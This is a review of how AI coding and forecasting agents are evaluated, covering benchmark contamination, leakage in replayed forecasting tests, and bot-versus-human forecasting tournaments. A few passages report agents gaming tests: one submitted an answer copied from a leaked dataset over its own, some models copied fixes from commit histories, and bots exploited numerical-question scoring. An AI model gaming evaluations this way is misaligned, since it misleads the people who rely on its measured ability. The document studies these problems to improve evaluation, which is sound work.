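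*DVBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that verify chip designs, checked for memorisation with masked text. It hid two passages in each of 60 task descriptions and asked four models to fill them in, which gave 480 answers. The models recovered between 0% and 5% of the passages exactly. This suggests that they had not memorised the descriptions, but the test allowed one guess and counted only exact matches, so it would have missed a model that remembered the content in different words.

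Repeating a task can also reveal whether a model remembers the solution. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) has a model solve the same task in several separate sessions, on the theory that remembered solutions come out the same while reasoned ones vary. But reasoned solutions may also match, since a simple bug may have only one sensible fix. The same paper cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% of the time for tasks from outside the benchmark. The second figure is a baseline for how often good guessing is enough.

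A probe may miss memorized material simply because the tester asked badly, and finding such material doesn't show how much it raised the score.

### SWE-bench Verified

To avoid bad questions when testing for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question the models. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 received the description, the human-written fix and the tests. It then had 15 turns to get the same information from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and could change its approach after each answer. A judge model rated how much new detail the tested model revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

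All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a fix to the astronomy library Astropy had changed, and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the corrected rule for valid usernames when given only the task's ID. OpenAI published these examples without saying how many of the 500 tasks were affected.

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, estimated the effect on scores. They didn't ask models to recall fixes, because an agent can work out an obvious fix without memory or express a remembered one in different code. Their method has two stages:

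1. They look for code that recurs within a project but is rare elsewhere and hard to guess from its context, then test whether the model can complete it. Many correct completions indicate that the project was in the training data.
2. They check whether the fix was still in the project's public code just before the model's knowledge cutoff. If it was, the training data probably contained it.

On three open models with known training data, the second stage separated contaminated from clean tasks well on SWE-bench Verified, with an AUC of 0.94 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Wu and colleagues then applied the method to entries submitted up to October 2025. For eight of the top ten entries, it left 174 of the 500 tasks as clean. The ten entries' scores were 5% to 12% lower on the clean tasks, in relative terms. The results for the top entry were:

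| Estimated time for a human | Solved, all tasks | Solved, clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 169 of 194 (87%) | 48 of 57 (84%) |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 205 of 261 (79%) | 73 of 91 (80%) |
| 1 to 4 hours | 19 of 42 (45%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| Over 4 hours | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| All | 394 of 500 (79%) | 130 of 174 (75%) |

Some of this drop comes from the clean tasks being harder, not from memory. Tasks that take one to four hours make up 14% of the clean tasks but 8% of the full benchmark. If the top entry had kept its usual pass rate at each level of difficulty, the harder mix would have lowered its score from 78.8% to 76.3%, which is more than half of its 4.1-point drop. The harder mix also accounts for about three of the eight points the tenth entry lost.

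Wu and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memory when bugs are harder, because all ten entries fell by at least 20% on the tasks of one to four hours. The evidence for this is thin. With only 25 clean tasks at that level, the top entry's pass rate has a standard error of almost 10 percentage points. The ten entries also faced largely the same tasks, and seven of them used Claude 4 models, so their drops are not ten independent results.

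The drop shrinks for newer models, from 42.5% for the 2023 model to about 5% in 2025. Newer models have usually seen more of the fixes, so less exposure can't explain the trend. They can probably solve more tasks they haven't seen, although the harder mix of tasks may also lower weak models' scores more.

Contamination therefore seems to have added a few points to the leading scores by late 2025, enough to change the ranking of the top models but far too little to explain the rise from 40% to above 80%. The true effect could be larger, since some tasks counted as clean may have leaked through older copies of the code or discussions of the bug. The data also exclude models from 2026. OpenAI argues that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it. This is plausible for the last few points, because the tests for the remaining tasks often require details that the task descriptions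 omit.

Anthropic kept using the benchmark but removed suspicious tasks. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that the release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe screening three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation and excluding the flagged tasks from the headline scores. A drawback of this approach is that removing tasks can also change a test's difficulty, as it did for Wu and colleagues, who were left with a harder mix.

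A benchmark can be less contaminated than its predecessor and still measure ability poorly. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, partly because its probe found fewer and milder leaks there, but it later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that an audit then judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken. Some had tests so weak that incomplete solutions passed, but most of the faults could make a correct solution fail.

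### Answers found during the test

An agent with web access can look up a test's answers even if it hasn't memorised them. Han and colleagues call this search-time contamination. They tested three search agents from Perplexity on questions from three benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. They then searched the agents' logs for copies of the test on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets.

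On Humanity's Last Exam, each agent found such a copy for about 3.4% of the questions. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge, and 2% to 4% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. In one case an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in the copied dataset and submitted the copied answer instead.

These questions might have been easier than the rest, so the team ran the same ones again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%. Because only about 3% of the questions were affected, this changes the overall score by half a point at most, which matters only when competitors' scores are very close.

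The count covers only one website, so it is a minimum. When the team blocked every page dated after a benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA also fell. Some of those pages probably contained answers, but others may have been legitimate sources. The filter also misses pages without a recorded date. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never opened Hugging Face pages, possibly because their search tools couldn't read them, so better tools could make the problem worse. Forecasting replays have a similar weakness because archived web pages can reveal what happened later.

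Coding agents can also find answers in their copy of the project. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record every change to the code. Blocking websites doesn't prevent this, so the tester has to delete the later history from the agent's copy and read the logs to see where solutions came from.

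### Fresh tasks and competitions

Refreshed benchmarks add new questions so that models are less likely to have trained on them. LiveBench takes questions from sources such as recent news and research papers, LiveCodeBench adds new programming problems, and SWE-rebench adds recent software issues. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) notes that LiveBench also keeps its newest questions private for a time.

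New tasks help prevent an agent from recalling answers it saw in training, but it may still be able to look them up. An agent with web access can find the fix for a new bug if the project has already merged it. Private questions are safer, but to test a closed model, the tester has to send them to the developer's servers and trust the developer not to keep them.

Refreshing the tasks also makes scores harder to compare over time. If a model scores 70% on the spring tasks and its successor scores 70% on the autumn tasks, the successor may be no better, or the autumn tasks may be harder. If the old model is still available, testing it on the autumn tasks shows which is true. Each batch of new tasks is also fairly small, so luck has more effect on which models rank highest.

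Sculley and colleagues, who worked on the competition platform Kaggle, propose a stricter rule: treat a test as leaked as soon as anyone puts it online or sends it to a model. Under that rule no published benchmark can be used twice, so they want the field to rely on competitions in which many teams face the same unseen tasks at the same time. Their view draws on Kaggle's history, in which reusing leaderboards did little harm but leaks repeatedly spoiled contests.

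They describe three ways to keep the answers out of reach:

- **Wait for the answer.** In the CAFA 5 contest, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins that laboratories had not yet determined. The organisers scored the predictions months later, after scientists had published new results.
- **Write new tasks.** For the AI Mathematical Olympiad, an international team of mathematicians composed new problems.
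- **Collect the test data after the deadline.** The Konwinski Prize froze the submitted coding agents for three months and then tested them on GitHub issues that had appeared in the meantime.

Competitions can still leak labels in ways that waiting for the answer wouldn't prevent. In a contest to find artificial signals in radio telescope data, the organisers had processed the files in order of their correct labels, so the timestamps revealed the labels. The artificial signals also differed slightly from the real background in numerical precision.

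The proposal also has drawbacks. Nobody can repeat a competition under the original conditions, which Sculley and colleagues accept because they consider protection from leaks more important than reproducibility. Kaggle's safest format runs each entry on Kaggle's own computers without a network connection, which excludes any model whose developer won't provide a copy. That rules out most of the strongest models, so a competition that includes them has to let them run on their developers' servers. Even then, the answers can't leak if they don't exist until after the models have responded.

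## Replaying the past to test forecasting agents

Testing an agent on future events rules out leaks, but a forecast about an event six months away takes six months to score. In a replay, the tester asks about a past event and hides whatever appeared after a chosen date, so the forecast can be scored at once. The difficulty is keeping the agent from finding or remembering the answer.

*Backtesting with LLMs*, a post by FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, explains that backtesting is hard when a forecaster can't forget what happened. A simple trading rule has nothing to forget, so it is easy to backtest. Human investors do remember, so nobody can test what they would have done before the 2016 Brexit vote. A language model can't forget either, but its training data ends at some date, so developers can test it on events between that date and the present. Testing on earlier events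 would require an older, weaker model. The usable period also keeps moving, because questions expire once developers train new models on the months they cover.

### How a replay works

FABench, which Wang and colleagues released in October 2026, works as follows:

1. Language-model agents look for events that were pending on 1 July 2026, using calendars of scheduled releases, news and the prediction market Polymarket, and turn them into yes-or-no questions. One of the 287 questions asks whether the Bank of Korea would hold its base rate at 2.50% on 16 July.
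2. The builders set the forecast date, here the start of 1 July.
3. The agent does its research with a search tool and a page reader, making up to 100 calls per question. The tools return archived news from before the date, screened web pages, or both. They block prediction-market sites, where the agent could simply copy the traders' forecast.
4. The agent returns a probability. Without search, the models extrapolated from the bank's long series of holds and gave another hold a probability of 0.60 to 0.83. With search, they found a split vote on the bank's committee, guidance from its governor and accelerating inflation, and none went above 0.30.
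5. A program calculates the Brier score. The bank raised its rate, so searching improved every model's score on this question. If Polymarket had a matching question, its price just before the forecast date serves as a human forecast for comparison.

In a backtest, the questions and the archive stay fixed, so a developer can change one part of the agent and run the test again the same day. A live test can't be repeated this way, because the news has changed by the second run.

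### Pages that changed after their listed date

Many forecasting studies have hidden the answer with a search engine's date filter, the easiest method. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests how well these filters work. The researchers took 393 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus and searched for pages from before the date each question opened. They retrieved about 100 pages per question, and a language model graded each page for information from after that date.

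| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly hints at the outcome | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that reveals the answer | 41% | 55% |

One question from November 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google's date filter let through a 2017 missile database that its editors had updated through 2023, and a 2016 article that mentioned a December 2023 launch only in its list of related articles. Checking the date on the page doesn't solve the problem. For a question about NATO's membership, one page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. Even an omission can reveal the answer. A CNN timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without listing a war, which showed that there hadn't been one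 by 2024.

El Lahib's team measured the effect on scores by having gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.24 both without search results and with clean pages, but 0.11 with pages that leaked strongly. This is an extreme case, because the team picked questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer, and the model saw about five leaking pages without the clean ones that would normally appear alongside them.

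The percentages in the table are also uncertain. With 100 pages per question, a grader that wrongly reported an answer on 0.5% of pages would wrongly flag about 40% of questions. The large improvement in the Brier score suggests that many of the leaks are real, although a grader with access to the answer may also flag early pages that only predicted it.

Leaks are rarer for recent dates, since editors have had less time to change the pages. On Google, the share of pages with later information fell from 46% for questions opened in 2021 to 27% for those opened in 2025.

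### Search rankings shaped by later events

An unchanged page can still leak information about later events through its rank in search results. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. A search for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 returned an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College. Screening each page for later facts can't catch this kind of leak, because the pages contain none.

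FutureSearch keeps later edits out of its evidence by collecting web pages while a question is still open. Its agents save 10,000 to 20,000 pages per question, and the forecasting agents later search only this collection. But according to Wang and colleagues, the search tool still uses live Google results to order the saved pages. FABench instead ranks the pages in its archive with BM25, a formula that scores each page by how often the query's words occur in it and how rare those words are in the archive. This ranking uses no data from after the forecast date. Paleka and colleagues warn that simple methods like this may find much worse evidence.

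### Questions that give away their own answers

An agent that realises it is being tested on a past question can sometimes infer the answer without any evidence, because the tester must already know it. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a tester replays the question in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the tester can only know the answer already if it is no. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of the test.

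FABench breaks this rule at least once. Wang and colleagues cite a Polymarket question on whether OpenAI would release GPT-6 by 30 September 2026. They included only markets that had resolved by 16 September, and a market with a 30 September deadline could only have resolved to yes by then. Two of the tested agents also ran on GPT-6 models, so an agent with access to its model's name could infer the answer. The prompt gave the date as 1 July, but the software that ran the GPT models also showed them the real date. Half of the benchmark's questions have deadlines within 62 days of the forecast date, early enough that they could have resolved either way by the cutoff.

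Questions written from news articles have a related flaw. News mostly covers things that happened, so the question itself can hint at the answer. One dataset asks whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers got more than 80% of this dataset's yes-or-no questions right. To avoid such questions, FABench draws many of its events from schedules published before the forecast date and sets numerical thresholds by fixed rules. Its builders acknowledge that they wrote some of the other questions when they could see the outcomes.

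A benchmark can also select questions by how well the evidence predicts the outcome. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replays Polymarket questions with a frozen copy of Reddit and scores each forecast against both the outcome and the market price at the time. Wang and colleagues object that Hindcast keeps only markets where earlier Reddit posts strongly supported the winning side. An agent that trusts Reddit will therefore do better on Hindcast than it would on new questions.

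### Models that know more than their cutoff suggests

Developers publish knowledge cutoffs to tell users when answers may be out of date, and don't guarantee that a model has no information about later events. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no information about any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They caution that the answer may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing the meeting in October.

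A model's release date is a safer limit, but it shortens the window for replays. Most of the models tested on FABench came out after 1 July, and Claude Opus 5.5 has a stated cutoff of June 2026. Wang and colleagues argue that none of the models had memorised the outcomes, because without search the best one had a squared error only 19% lower than always forecasting 0.5. This rules out widespread memorisation, but a model could have memorised a few outcomes without noticeably lowering its error.

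*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much old questions can inflate a model's score. Without search, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 69.2% of 120 questions, but only 52.7% of the 55 that opened after its August 2025 cutoff. These figures imply that it got about 83% of the 65 older questions right. Memory probably explains much of the gap, but the older questions may also have been easier.

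### Closed archives and filtered search

The main choice in building a replay is between a closed archive, which is safer, and the live web, which contains more evidence. WorldReasoner and *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) use an archive. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) filters the live web. FABench uses both.

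| System | Questions | Evidence | Protection against leaks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSim, May 2026 | 330, written from Al Jazeera articles | 7.4 million news articles | New articles appear day by day, no web access | Best agent right on 25% |
| WorldReasoner, June 2026 | 345, from news and Polymarket | 14,141 articles | Hides articles from after the forecast date | 59% right without search, 69% with it |
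| Agentic Time Machine, June 2026 | 61 from the FutureX forecasting benchmark, 80 from Polymarket | Live web | A filter that knows the answer | Filter lowers scores by 25 to 37 points out of 100 |
| FABench, October 2026 | 287, mostly written by language-model agents | 20.1 million news pages and the live web | A filter that sees neither question nor answer | Search helps all eight models |

FutureSim replays January to March 2026 one day at a time. Agents can revise their forecasts as news arrives, and they learn the answer to each question when it resolves. They must come up with possible answers themselves and may submit up to five per question, each with a probability. To score a question, FutureSim takes the difference between each answer's probability and its outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), squares these differences, and subtracts their sum from 1. The true answer is included with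 a probability of 0 if the agent didn't submit it. An agent that puts all its probability on the correct answer scores 1, one that makes no forecast scores 0, and one that puts it all on a single wrong answer scores −1.

This scoring penalizes overconfidence. If an agent gives a single answer with probability *p* and is right a quarter of the time, its average score is 0.5*p* − *p*², which is negative whenever *p* is above 0.5. The best agent, based on GPT-5.5, still gave its top answer a probability of at least 0.5 on 27% of the questions it got wrong. The open-weight models scored below zero in their standard harnesses but above zero in a harness that Goel and colleagues built for the task, so the results depend on the harness as well as the model.

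WorldReasoner shows how much a leak can raise accuracy. Averaged over six models, accuracy was 68.8% with articles published up to the middle of each question's forecast period, 74.7% with articles published up to a day before the answer came out, and 88.8% with the live web.

Agentic Time Machine tries to give agents the breadth of the live web without revealing the answers to the forecasting questions. A language model reads the question, the correct answer and each search result, and removes anything that reveals the answer or carries a later date. In one question, agents had to forecast Apple's highest share price on 23 January 2026. The GPT-5.4 agent gave the exact figure, $249.41, in all three runs without the filter, and answered $250.90, $250.92 and $252.40 with it.

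Chai and colleagues checked 150 search outputs and 150 page visits by hand. The filter missed two of 26 leaks in the search outputs and none of 41 in the pages. The miss rate per search is low, at two in 150, but an agent may search dozens of times per question. An agent that ran 30 searches per question would receive at least one leak on about a third of the questions if the misses were independent. The true share is probably lower, since leaks tend to cluster on the same questions.

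The filter also blocked 14 safe pages. One was a *Variety* article, published two days before the Oscar nominations, that correctly predicted a Best Picture nomination for *Bugonia*. A wrong prediction would have been less likely to trigger the filter, so the remaining evidence is biased against the true answer. FABench avoids this bias because its filter checks only whether a page was public before the forecast date. It withheld 16% of pages. When Wang and colleagues repeated 3,087 of the filter's decisions with more reasoning, they found only 14 pages that had wrongly passed.

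FABench tests agents with screened web search and with an archive that contains no pages from after the forecast date. Agents did better with web search, but by an average of only 0.9 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Any leaks that remain after screening therefore probably add little, unless the web pages are otherwise less useful than the archive.

The leading agents roughly matched Polymarket's prices on the 54 questions that had a market. But half of the markets FABench took its questions from had no more than about $10,400 in total trading, so some of these prices may have been poor forecasts.

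All 287 questions also share one forecast date, so a single surprise can affect many answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of an agent that in September 2024 treats one party's victory in the US election as certain. It has roughly an even chance of doing very well on every question that depends on the result, so it might top a leaderboard. They recommend testing on several dates, and an earlier run of FABench, set on 1 March 2026, suggests that the date can matter. Searching the archive raised every model's score in the July set, but lowered it for two of the three models tested on 232 questions from March. One of those two, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was among the models that searching helped in the July set. The March run used an earlier version of the test environment and allowed fewer searches, so the date may not be the only reason for the difference.

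### Do replay scores predict live scores?

Chai and colleagues compared replay scores on 61 old FutureX questions with live scores from one week of the same benchmark in May 2026, and found a correlation of 0.92 across 11 points.

The 11 points are much weaker evidence than they seem because they come from only five forecasting methods. The team ran three of the methods three times each in the replay and plotted every run against that method's live score. With five independent points, a correlation of 0.92 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.99. Four of the five methods also used the same model, GPT-5.4, in different arrangements.

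A high correlation also wouldn't show that the filter works. Chai's team tested five models with and without the filter. Scores roughly doubled without it, but only GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 swapped places in the ranking. A leaky replay might therefore predict the live ranking nearly as well, while greatly overstating the agents' accuracy.

In their August 2026 survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues wrote that the agreement between replay and live performance "remains unknown". That is slightly too strong, because they overlooked the comparison of the two in Agentic Time Machine, which they cited. But they were right that replay still needs direct validation. FutureSearch also warns against assuming that its replay scores carry over to its commercial forecasts. The replay questions resolve within months, while its company forecasts extend more than five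 years ahead.

A better test would be to have the same agents forecast the same questions twice, first live and then in a replay set to the same date. Consistently higher scores in the replay would probably be due to leaks, while lower scores would probably mean the replay was missing evidence. Wang and colleagues plan a live leaderboard with questions from FABench's pipeline, which would make this comparison possible, but they have not yet reported any live scores.

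## Live forecasting tournaments

A live tournament needs no filters or archives, because the answers don't exist yet when the agents forecast. By summer 2026, the best AI systems had roughly caught up with expert human forecasters in these tournaments, but none had convincingly beaten market prices.

### One round, from question to score

The forecasting platform Metaculus also runs contests for AI bots, which Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes: a main tournament every four months with $50,000 in prizes, and a small one called MiniBench every two weeks. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* explains how the main tournament worked in spring 2026, when 173 bots took part:

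1. Metaculus publishes a question together with background and exact rules for deciding the answer. One question asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Of all the questions, 56% had a yes-or-no answer, 31% asked for a number and 13% offered several options.
2. Each bot downloads the question, searches for evidence and submits its probabilities. For a number, it submits a whole probability distribution. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* adds that no human may help and that every forecast must come with a comment explaining the reasoning.
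3. The question closes after 90 minutes, and the forecast standing at that moment counts. Half an hour later the next question opens, day and night.
4. Once the outcome is known, weeks or months later, Metaculus applies the published rules to decide the answer.
5. A program scores the forecasts and adds up each bot's scores.

The rules for resolving a question don't always give a clear answer. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions, including one that it had also given to human experts and found too ambiguous to resolve. Metaculus expects somewhat noisier results from MiniBench because software writes and resolves its questions.

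### Scoring rules that reward honesty

The Brier score is called a proper scoring rule because it rewards forecasters for reporting what they actually believe. Many natural-looking rules aren't proper. Suppose the penalty were the gap between the forecast and the outcome, without squaring. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance would then expect a penalty of 0.7 × (1 − *p*) + 0.3 × *p* for reporting *p*. The expected penalty is lowest at *p* = 1, so they would minimize it by claiming to be certain.

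Metaculus uses another proper rule, the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes misplaced certainty much more severely than the Brier score and, unlike the Brier score, has no maximum penalty. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance gets a Brier score of 0.81 and a logarithmic score of −2.3, while one who gave it a 1% chance gets 0.98 and −4.6.

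To compare two forecasters on the same question, Metaculus calculates a head-to-head score:

100 × ln(first forecaster's probability / second forecaster's probability)

If a bot gives 60% to an event that happens and a human gives it 75%, the bot scores 100 × ln(0.60/0.75), or about −22. The ranking is based on the peer score, which compares each bot with all the others in a similar way, so a peer score of zero means average accuracy.

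Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting its true beliefs, but this doesn't necessarily give it the best chance of coming first. Exaggerated forecasts lower the average score but widen the range of possible results, which can improve the chance of an exceptional one. Some bots also exploited the scoring of numerical questions. When the answer had to be a whole number, such as a count of aircraft deliveries, they put all their probability on whole numbers. This raised their scores without making their forecasts more informative, and Metaculus converted such questions to a format in which the trick doesn't work.

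### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus pays ten Pro Forecasters, people with excellent records on its platform, to answer about a third of the questions. They have three days for each question and can read each other's forecasts and comments. Bots can't access these forecasts or comments, so they can't copy the Pros.

Metaculus compares a team of bots with a team of Pros, using a combined forecast for each team (the median for yes-or-no questions). To choose the bot team, it ranks the bots on the questions that the Pros didn't answer and takes the top ten. This avoids the selection bias described earlier, because the questions used to choose the team aren't used in the comparison.

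| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | About −7 to 6 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave about 18% less probability to the actual outcome than the Pros did. The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published on 1 December. The summer interval in the table is calculated from the reported p-value of 0.935. This interval is wider than the spring one, so the summer result is not stronger evidence of equality, even though the score is closer to zero. Together, the two seasons show that the large gap of 2025 has gone,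 but the Pros could still be a few points ahead or behind.

In spring, the Pro team did better than the bot team on 64% of the questions, but the bot team won by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot on the shared questions. By summer four did, although Pros still held six of the top ten places.

Adding more bots to the team didn't help. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the Pros, because its median included many weak forecasts. The software around the model has become more important. The best of Metaculus's own simple bots, which search for news and run a prompt of about 30 lines, came second in the second quarter of 2025 but only 18th in spring 2026. The ranking among the leaders means little, though. Metaculus found that the top ten bots in spring had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide.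 One bot had an average good enough for the top five but placed 41st, because the ranking uses total scores and the bot had answered only 51 questions.

Bots and people also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup. On 20 August 2026, a bot called laertes led the summer Cup with 661 points, ahead of a human with 621. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) counted five AI agents in the top ten. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company whose bot came third in the spring Cup. A year earlier, he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he now considers them close.

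### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The bots and Pros answered the same questions, so their scores needed no correction for difficulty. *Beyond Brier* points out that if everyone answers every question, subtracting the same number from everyone's score on a question doesn't change the ranking. When forecasters answer different questions, a raw average can be badly misleading, because forecasting whether the sun will rise earns a better Brier score than forecasting a close election.

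Suppose agent A answers questions 1 and 2 with Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.16, and agent B answers questions 2 and 3 with 0.20 and 0.30. B's average is worse by 0.15, but on question 2, which both answered, B is worse by only 0.04. If the agents' relative ability is the same on every question, the remaining 0.11 comes from B's harder set. Statisticians extend this reasoning to thousands of forecasts with a two-way fixed-effects model, which treats each score as the sum of a forecaster effect, a question effect and noise.

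ForecastBench has an extreme version of this problem. Its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. But the 39 superforecasters answered only one round of questions, on 21 July 2024, and the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* acknowledges that the latest models answered none of the same questions.

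For questions taken from prediction markets, the organisers use the market as the link. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis published under a pseudonym, worked through the calculation from the benchmark's public code:

1. For each question, the program takes the forecaster's squared error and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecast was due. The superforecasters' average error was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Negative means better than the market.
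2. It adds the market's average error over the whole pool of questions, which was 0.0769 on 11 August 2026. This gives 0.0596.
3. It converts the result to the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √0.0596), or 75.6.

In the organisers' simulations, a difficulty-adjusted ranking correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for the ordinary Brier score. The published index is still hard to compare over time. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. Later questions had been harder for the market, which raised the number added in step 2. Comparing an AI system with the superforecasters therefore requires figures from the same day.

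The method also assumes that market prices were as accurate in 2026 as in 2024. If they have become more accurate, today's systems are being compared with a better benchmark than the superforecasters were, and the adjustment makes them look worse than they are. Hard questions, by contrast, make entrants look better relative to the market. Dominus found that when the market's error on a question rises by one unit, the average entrant's error rises by only about two-thirds of a unit. This effect is small for strong forecasters, and correcting for it would change the superforecasters' score by 0.0006.

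### ForecastBench: level with a two-year-old human score

Each ForecastBench round has 500 questions. Half are market questions, taken from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other half are dataset questions, which software generates from data on armed conflicts, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. The overall score weights the two halves equally, so the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions count as much in total as their 521 dataset questions.

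In the first comparison, in 2024, the superforecasters clearly beat every language model. In October 2025 they still led by 0.017 Brier points, and the organisers extrapolated that the best AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported that humans still led on market questions in April 2026, by 80.3 to 75.8. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a financial interest in the result.

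AI then caught up with the superforecasters somewhat earlier than the organisers' central estimate. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, AI systems matched them on dataset questions in May, and by mid-July a system from Cassi AI had passed them on market questions. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. On 11 August its index on market questions was 76.6, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters.

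The organisers describe systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, with one-sided p-values of 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the other two companies. This does not establish parity, because a test can also miss a real difference when there is too little data, and the human side of the market comparison has only 57 questions. One superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that new systems enter every two weeks, so one will eventually beat a fixed human score by chance. The organisers planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would replace the old baseline and have both sides answer the same questions.

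Early rankings also depend on short-term questions. When a system enters the main leaderboard after 50 days, none of its forecasts for six months or ten years ahead has resolved. According to the organisers' analysis, only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter on market questions after 50 days stay in the top quarter. The organisers' preliminary leaderboard uses only dataset questions and typically ranks a system about ten days after it submits. In July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on it. The Metaculus tournaments cover a slightly longer period, but their spring questions all resolved within about five months.

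We can't learn much from either tournament about less ordinary questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), which draws on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, agrees that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions. But about a year earlier, when the institute tested models on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, they did significantly worse. The experts Alexander spoke to thought that AI still trailed the best superforecasters on these. Both AI and human forecasters also do poorly on questions about AI itself. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.

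### Copying the market price

An entrant can do fairly well on ForecastBench's market questions by copying the market price that the organisers include in the question, which is taken ten days before the forecasts are due. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites the organisers' finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown.

Dominus calculated what an entrant would score by submitting the shown price unchanged. This "copier line" was 70.9 on 11 August, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries were at or below it. The organisers' simple baseline models answered the same questions with and without the price. Their median score was 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, and the latter is barely above the score for a constant 50% forecast. The price therefore accounted for nearly all of these models' apparent skill, and they would have scored higher by submitting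 it unchanged.

Dominus also tested 527 forecasters for an edge over the market. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The test uses the market price on the due date, which is ten days newer and more accurate than the price in the question, so the article overstates the result when it describes the 442 as worse than the price they had been shown. An agent that copied the shown price would also tend to fail. The test is fairer for agents that can search the web, because they could look up the newer price.

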